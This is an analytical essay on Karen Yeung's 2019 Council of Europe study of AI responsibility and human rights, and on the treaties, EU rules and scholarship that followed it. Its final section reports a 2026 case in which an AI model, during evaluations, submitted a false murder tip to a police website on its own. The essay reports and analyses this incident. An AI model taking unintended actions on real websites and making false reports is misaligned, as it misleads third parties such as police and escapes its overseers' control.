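People can also waive some rights by consenting. Someone who wants a free service may agree to almost any use of their data, so Yeung fears that Article 8 alone would offer little protection. She prefers the core principles of data protection law, which bind the organisation whatever the individual agrees to. These principles include collecting no more data than necessary and specifying the purpose in advance.

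The contrast is less sharp than Yeung makes it. Consent is one of the grounds on which European law allows data processing. In a footnote, she cites *Scoppola v Italy (No. 2)* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a waiver of fair trial rights must be unequivocal, come with minimum safeguards and not conflict with an important public interest. If the court applied a similar test to Article 8, a hurried click on "I agree" might not be a valid waiver.

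Yeung's deeper concern is the socio-technical foundations that all rights depend on, and she draws on two legal scholars to explain it. One of them, Mireille Hildebrandt, argues that law takes certain technical conditions for granted. Those conditions change in a "smart" environment, which constantly collects data and anticipates what people will do, and this changes what it means to think and choose for oneself.

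Julie Cohen develops this with the idea of affordances, the actions that the design of an object or place makes possible. Lawyers have assumed, usually without saying so, that nobody could watch everyone at once and that people could always find somewhere to gather. These were facts about the physical world, so no right had to guarantee them. If a city installs facial recognition in its main square, people keep their right to protest there, but they can no longer do it anonymously, and some may stay at home. Cohen concludes that rights need a new vocabulary that takes account of how technology is built, and that adding a few more rights would not be enough. Yeung finds this persuasive, and adds that no institution currently monitors these shared foundations.

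Judges can adapt old rights to new conditions. The drafters of Article 8 in 1950 were not thinking of databases, yet the court now uses it to protect personal data. Yeung accepts that the existing framework can reasonably be expected to deal with many of the new threats, but she argues that adaptation helps least when the harm is collective. A right to meaningful human contact, for example, might help one patient in a care home without stopping society from replacing carers with machines.

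This answer supports new institutions better than a new vocabulary. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated Article 8 by doing too little about climate change. It let an association bring the case but rejected the complaints of four individual women, who did not meet its test for victim status. Climate change is also a harm that builds up from many small contributions and affects everyone, and the court dealt with it by interpreting an existing right broadly and changing who could complain. Something similar might work for AI. But judges can only decide the cases that reach them, so Yeung's point about monitoring still holds.

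### The four findings and Appendix A

Yeung highlights four findings in her conclusion:

1. States need effective ways to prevent human rights violations, because AI systems work fast and at scale and many violations cause no tangible harm. This may require collective complaints and a renewed understanding of rights.
2. Responsibility for rights violations is strict, while for tangible harm states must choose among several models, openly and democratically.
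3. Governments should support research on technical protection and auditing, and it should involve lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers.
4. Voluntary codes are not enough. Protection requires public participation in setting standards, and independent authorities with the resources and powers to enforce them.

The second finding is the weakest because its claim about strict responsibility is only partly right, but the other three findings do not depend on it.

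Yeung groups the practical suggestions under three headings in Appendix A, which opens with a warning that they are "not intended as recommendations" but only invite discussion. Most of the suggestions begin with words such as "consider" or "encourage".

Under prospective responsibility, states might require a human rights impact assessment before deployment, with a public statement of how the designers resolved conflicts between values. They might also require testing before release and periodically afterwards, and accredit professional auditors who owe duties of loyalty and good faith. For the most dangerous applications, states might require public consultation and approval by an independent authority, and they might ban some.

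Under historic responsibility, states might look for gaps in their liability laws, agree on who is responsible by default and consider compulsory insurance. Yeung also suggests that developers who exercised due diligence might bear less responsibility in certain narrow circumstances. That would move the law from strict responsibility towards negligence, and she does not explain how it fits with her second finding. She suggests the procedure under the European Social Charter, a Council of Europe treaty on social and economic rights, as a possible model for collective complaints. The procedure allows trade unions and certain other organisations to complain without first finding an individual victim.

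The third heading concerns human rights themselves. States might draw up a new convention on human rights in a networked digital age and set up a "global observatory" to track the cumulative effects of AI. They might also take precautions against algorithms whose interactions could cause a catastrophe that no single company could foresee.

### What changed from the 2018 draft

The draft of November 2018 had much the same list, but Yeung worded several items more firmly.

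| Subject | 2018 draft | 2019 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' liability | A new standard "should include" a legal duty to compensate victims | It "could include" one |
| Testing | Impose legal duties to test | Consider such duties for complex systems that may directly and substantially affect human rights |
| Technical protection | Valuable only if the law requires it and outsiders review it | Consider giving it legal support |
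| Global observatory | Could also receive and investigate complaints, and refer them to human rights bodies | Monitors and reports |
| Collective complaints | No item | Consider introducing them |
| Interacting algorithms | Support a precautionary approach | Apply one, and consider bans and monitoring |
| New rights | Appendix B discusses two | No Appendix B |

The change on liability is smaller than it looks, because the draft also made developing the new standard optional for states. The change to the observatory matters more. It would now only monitor and report, whereas the power to investigate complaints might have helped people who suspected a violation but could not prove it. The revision also strengthened the list in places, with a new item on collective complaints that partly makes up for this loss and firmer text on interacting algorithms.

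In Appendix B, Yeung favoured a right to "cognitive sovereignty", which would protect people's control over their own minds from manipulation and deception by governments and companies. Article 9 of the ECHR already protects freedom of thought, but it has mattered little in practice, so she thought a separate right might work better. Such a right would suit the evidence on chatbot persuasion better than privacy law does. But she left others to work out its exact content. The hardest part is defining where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, which a court would need to know.

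Yeung was much less keen on a right to meaningful human contact, which the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had suggested in 2017 for settings such as elderly care. The Assembly reported studies in which Paro, a soft robot seal, seemed to improve elderly patients' mood, but it worried that some people might come to treat a robot as a grandchild. Yeung shared this worry but doubted that a legal right would help. She argued that frail people seldom go to court, and that those who pay for care might respond to the threat of lawsuits by withdrawing the service altogether.

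The expert committee's records give only general reasons for the revision. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2018), the committee asked in September 2018 for concrete suggestions to policy makers that took account of "institutional affordability". Yeung gave the observatory its stronger powers in the November draft, after that request, so concern about cost does not easily explain the weaker version.

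The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2019) shows that in March 2019 the committee wanted Appendix A to be as concrete as possible and consistent with a recommendation to governments it was also drafting. The committee wanted a "reinvigoration" of human rights protection rather than an overhaul, which may be why the final text expresses more confidence in existing rights than the draft did. But it also said the study could go further than the recommendation. Neither report gives a reason for softening the wording on liability, taking complaints away from the observatory or dropping Appendix B.

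## How was the study received, and what law has followed?

The Council of Europe promoted the study in firmer language than Yeung had used in Appendix A. In its launch notice of 9 October 2019, it cited experts who thought governments "must ensure" that the companies profiting from AI bear the consequences of its adverse impacts, whereas Yeung mostly asks governments to consider doing this.

Seven weeks later, the Council of Europe used the study as a background paper at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. About 250 people attended, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Human Rights & AI Wrongs* (2019). Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs* (2019) summarizes what the speakers said. Joe McNamee, who had sat on MSI-AUT with Yeung, said that "it must not be profitable to cause harm" and that a democratic society should refuse some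 uses of AI altogether. David Reichel of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency called for human rights impact assessments. Cornelia Kutterer described a new office at Microsoft that turned the company's ethical principles into guidance for engineers, and Clara Neppel described the standards that IEEE was writing.

The speakers agreed that protecting human rights requires clear regulation, which would also help businesses know what to do. They thought facial recognition needed regulation most, especially when used on children. The organisers had also planned to compare "responsibility models", but neither account records anyone choosing among negligence, strict responsibility and insurance. The speakers answered the question in the session's title, "Who is responsible?", much more vaguely than the question of how to prevent harm.

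The University of Birmingham later submitted Yeung's study to the UK's 2021 research assessment, in the law category, as a report for an external body. This shows that the university thought well of the study. The exercise published no scores for individual works, so the submission doesn't show what the assessors thought.

### Traces in official documents

The official text closest to the study is a recommendation on algorithmic systems that the Committee of Ministers adopted on 8 April 2020. According to a Council of Europe data protection committee, MSI-AUT "prepared and finalised" the draft. Recommendations do not bind states, but this one is firmer than Appendix A. Under the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020), states should make human rights impact assessments mandatory for all high-risk systems and have independent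 experts review the assessments. If an assessment finds serious risks that nobody can reduce, public authorities should not use the system.

Several other items in the recommendation closely match Yeung's concerns. People should have a right to contest decisions and should not be able to waive it, which would avoid her problem with consent. Companies and states should get people's consent before running experiments on them that could significantly affect human rights. States should also watch for harm caused by interactions between systems and support research into "responsibility gaps", although the recommendation links these gaps to opacity, whereas Matthias linked them to loss of control.

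The recommendation does not adopt Yeung's claim about strict responsibility. It asks companies to exercise due diligence, as the UN Guiding Principles do.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the study. The preamble and the guidelines for states don't mention it. The committee was already drafting the recommendation in 2018, while Yeung was writing, so ideas could have passed in either direction. The two texts clearly share an origin, but that is not evidence that one led to the other.

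CAHAI, a Council of Europe committee set up to examine whether the organisation should create a legal framework for AI, cites Yeung's study in its *Feasibility Study* (2020). A footnote lists her study among earlier work, under the wrong title, *Accountability and AI*. CAHAI does not discuss her argument. Elsewhere it makes some of the same points without crediting her, for example that opacity and the number of people involved make it hard to identify who is responsible, and that the law should cover harm to society as well as to individuals.

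The dates also make it less likely that the published study played a large role. Jan Kleijssen, a Council of Europe director, told the forum that 47 governments had agreed in May 2019 to start work on a legal framework. The Committee of Ministers gave CAHAI its mandate on 11 September, four weeks before the study's launch. Officials could have read the draft, which Yeung posted online in December 2018, but they were also getting similar advice from others. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, for instance, recommended impact assessments and independent monitoring in May 2019.

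### What scholars made of it

Yeung developed the study's argument furthest. In *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (2020), a chapter subtitled "An End to Ethics Washing", she, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna argue that human rights should guide a system from its design onwards, and that developers should test it, keep evidence of how it works and answer to an independent authority with the power to punish. The chapter turns the study's scattered suggestions into a single procedure. Because Yeung co-wrote it, though, it is little evidence of whether she convinced anyone else.

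Nathalie Smuha's *Beyond the individual* (2021) distinguishes harm to society from harm to individuals and groups, and borrows remedies from environmental law. People would have rights to information, to participation and to go to court without showing that they had been harmed individually, and public bodies would monitor AI's effects on society. These proposals would achieve much of what Yeung wanted from collective complaints and a global observatory, and Smuha explains better than the study does why an individual victim should not be necessary.

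*Responsibility Frames and Digital Responsibilities Framework*, a chapter in a book on digital responsibilities, draws on Peter Cane and rejects an exclusive focus on blame, as Yeung does. But it treats responsibility as something that companies, public bodies and users negotiate, and it objects to placing all of it on designers. The objection is reasonable where a government buys a system and applies it badly. The chapter is less convincing when it asks users to take an equal share of responsibility, because Yeung's point about the imbalance of power applies to negotiations too. For example, people who cannot tell that an algorithm has scored them cannot negotiate over who is responsible for the score.

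Published criticism of the study is scarce, perhaps because Yeung hedged her suggestions so heavily that there was little to attack. Citation counts are a poor guide to its influence because the draft and the final version circulated under different titles and CAHAI used a third.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

In May 2024, the Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the closest match to the new convention raised in Appendix A. Parties must provide remedies, manage risks, maintain independent oversight and ensure "accountability and responsibility" for adverse impacts. Each party can decide whether that means strict responsibility, negligence or something else, much as Yeung suggested for tangible harm. But the treaty relies on existing rights, so it does not provide the new vocabulary she hoped for.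 It also has no procedure for individual or collective complaints to an international body.

By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the EU had ratified it, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members (*Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member, so at least three member states and one other signatory still had to ratify, and the treaty could not enter into force before February 2027.

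The treaty's treatment of private companies matters most for Yeung's argument, because she wanted states to oblige companies to respect human rights. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must address the risks either by applying the treaty's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles directly, and Ukraine that it will take other measures. The EU will rely on its own AI Act.

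This falls short of what Yeung wanted, because a government could adopt weak measures and call them appropriate. The European signatories would still have positive obligations under the ECHR, but the United States and Japan have no such obligations.

### Assessments and bans

In November 2024, a Council of Europe committee also adopted HUDERIA, a method for carrying out the impact assessments that Yeung recommended. Users first analyse the context to decide whether a system needs closer study, then consult the people it may affect, assess the risks to their rights and plan how to reduce those risks. They repeat the process as the system or its setting changes. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, helped to develop the method. Its researchers had already written *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a public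 guide to CAHAI's findings.

HUDERIA meets Yeung's demand for a rigorous method covering all the rights at stake, but it is voluntary, so organisations that do not want to assess their systems do not have to use it.

The EU's AI Act does impose a narrower duty. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess how high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must notify a public authority of the results, but no independent expert has to review the assessment. The duty has been delayed because it belongs to the rules on high-risk systems, which EU legislators postponed in 2026. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

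Article 5 of the Act goes further than Appendix A by banning certain practices, and the bans have applied since February 2025. Some cover Yeung's examples. The ban on systems that infer emotions in schools would probably cover the Chinese cameras that alerted teachers to distracted pupils. The police may not use real-time facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The harm can be to a group, so this ban could apply to the case of the misled voters, but someone would still have to show that the harm was significant.

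The sentencing tools that worried Yeung are mostly lawful under the EU AI Act. The Act prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality, but it permits tools that help a judge weigh facts about past offences, and classifies them as high-risk.

There is little reason to credit the study with these bans. Yeung mentioned bans only in general terms. When CAHAI discussed "red lines" for mass surveillance, social scoring and covert manipulation in 2020, it cited other authors, and the EU had its own expert group on AI.

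### Liability for damage and for violations

The revised EU Product Liability Directive comes closest to strict responsibility. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

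The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or an invasion of privacy as such. Yeung drew almost exactly the same line between tangible harm and the violation of a right, but she treated strict responsibility as settled for violations and optional for tangible harm. EU law now makes strict responsibility the rule for much tangible harm, while a person whose rights a company has violated needs another legal basis, such as the right to compensation under data protection law.

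A manufacturer can generally avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence leaves part of the responsibility gap open, and the situation it covers resembles the one in which Matthias's argument is most plausible.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would still have required victims to prove fault, but would have made their cases easier to prove by letting courts presume a link between the fault and what the system did, and order companies to disclose evidence. It could have helped victims of discrimination, whom the product rules do not cover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

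EU law has made some progress on collective complaints. Recognised consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people over breaches of the AI Act or defective products. This would help the customers of a company that breaks the rules, but it would not obviously help the residents of a street that a navigation app has filled with traffic, because they may never have been the app's customers.

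None of these liability rules has a documented connection to the study. The Commission's own expert group on liability and new technologies, which reported in November 2019, is a much more likely source of the rules. Yeung's models are still useful for comparing the laws.

### How have the study's assumptions aged?

Yeung looked about five years ahead, to 2024, and assumed that progress would come from AI built for particular tasks. That assumption has not held up, since a single model can now write software, produce political arguments and operate websites. The European Commission made a similar mistake in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which sorted systems by the risk of their use. The European Parliament and the member states later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models.

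This weakens some of Yeung's suggestions more than others. An impact assessment works best when the assessor knows what a system is for and where it will run. A general-purpose model has no single setting, unlike the vacuum cleaner and the car in Yeung's examples. Its developer cannot list every use, and a business that builds on it may know little about how it was trained. Assessment before release is still worthwhile, but it can catch fewer problems, so monitoring during use matters more.

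The many hands problem has become harder for the same reason. Yeung's point that such systems choose their own intermediate goals describes today's AI agents better than it described most products of 2019. In a footnote, the study uses a scale from the Royal Academy of Engineering that runs from an ordinary car controlled by a human to an autonomous system that adapts and makes decisions. One agent can now move across much of that scale in an afternoon, depending on what its user asks for and how closely they supervise it.

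Yeung's demand for regulators with real powers has held up best. The EU's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The risk of a fine gives companies a stronger reason to respond than criticism of their ethics codes does.

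### The false police tip

An incident from 2026 is a useful test of the study's categories. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which its models had acted on real websites without anyone intending it. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. Detecting and reporting the tip took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. The study predates the incident by seven years, so applying its categories here extends Yeung's work and is not her own analysis.

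The tip did little or no tangible harm, and there is no sign that it violated anyone's rights. It could easily have been worse. If the police had believed a tip that named an innocent person, they might have searched that person's home or arrested them. In Europe, such a search or arrest would have raised questions under the ECHR, which does not apply in Philadelphia.

The responsibility gap hardly arises here. Anthropic developed the model, ran it and decided to give it internet access, so few others could be responsible. The company could not have predicted this particular tip, but it could have predicted that a model with live access might submit something false to a real website, and that is enough for a plausible charge of negligence. Its later decision to suspend live internet access for internal evaluations suggests that it could have prevented the tip.

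The culpability model gives a different result. Crimes of false reporting generally require someone to know the report is false, and apparently no human knew about the tip when the AI model sent it. Strict product liability would not help the police either, because such rules usually don't cover wasted time. So a company can be clearly responsible in the ordinary sense but owe nothing under several of the legal models.

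Prospective responsibility matters more in this case. Yeung's appendix recommends testing before release, but a test on the live internet can itself affect people outside the test. The 2020 recommendation is better on this point because it calls for special care when developers test systems in live environments. Faster monitoring would also have addressed the police's main complaint.

A single false tip is a nuisance, but if thousands of agents each sent one, detectives could lose real leads among them. No single tip would be worth a lawsuit. This is the collective action problem again, although the police, unlike Yeung's misled voter, can at least see the tips arriving.
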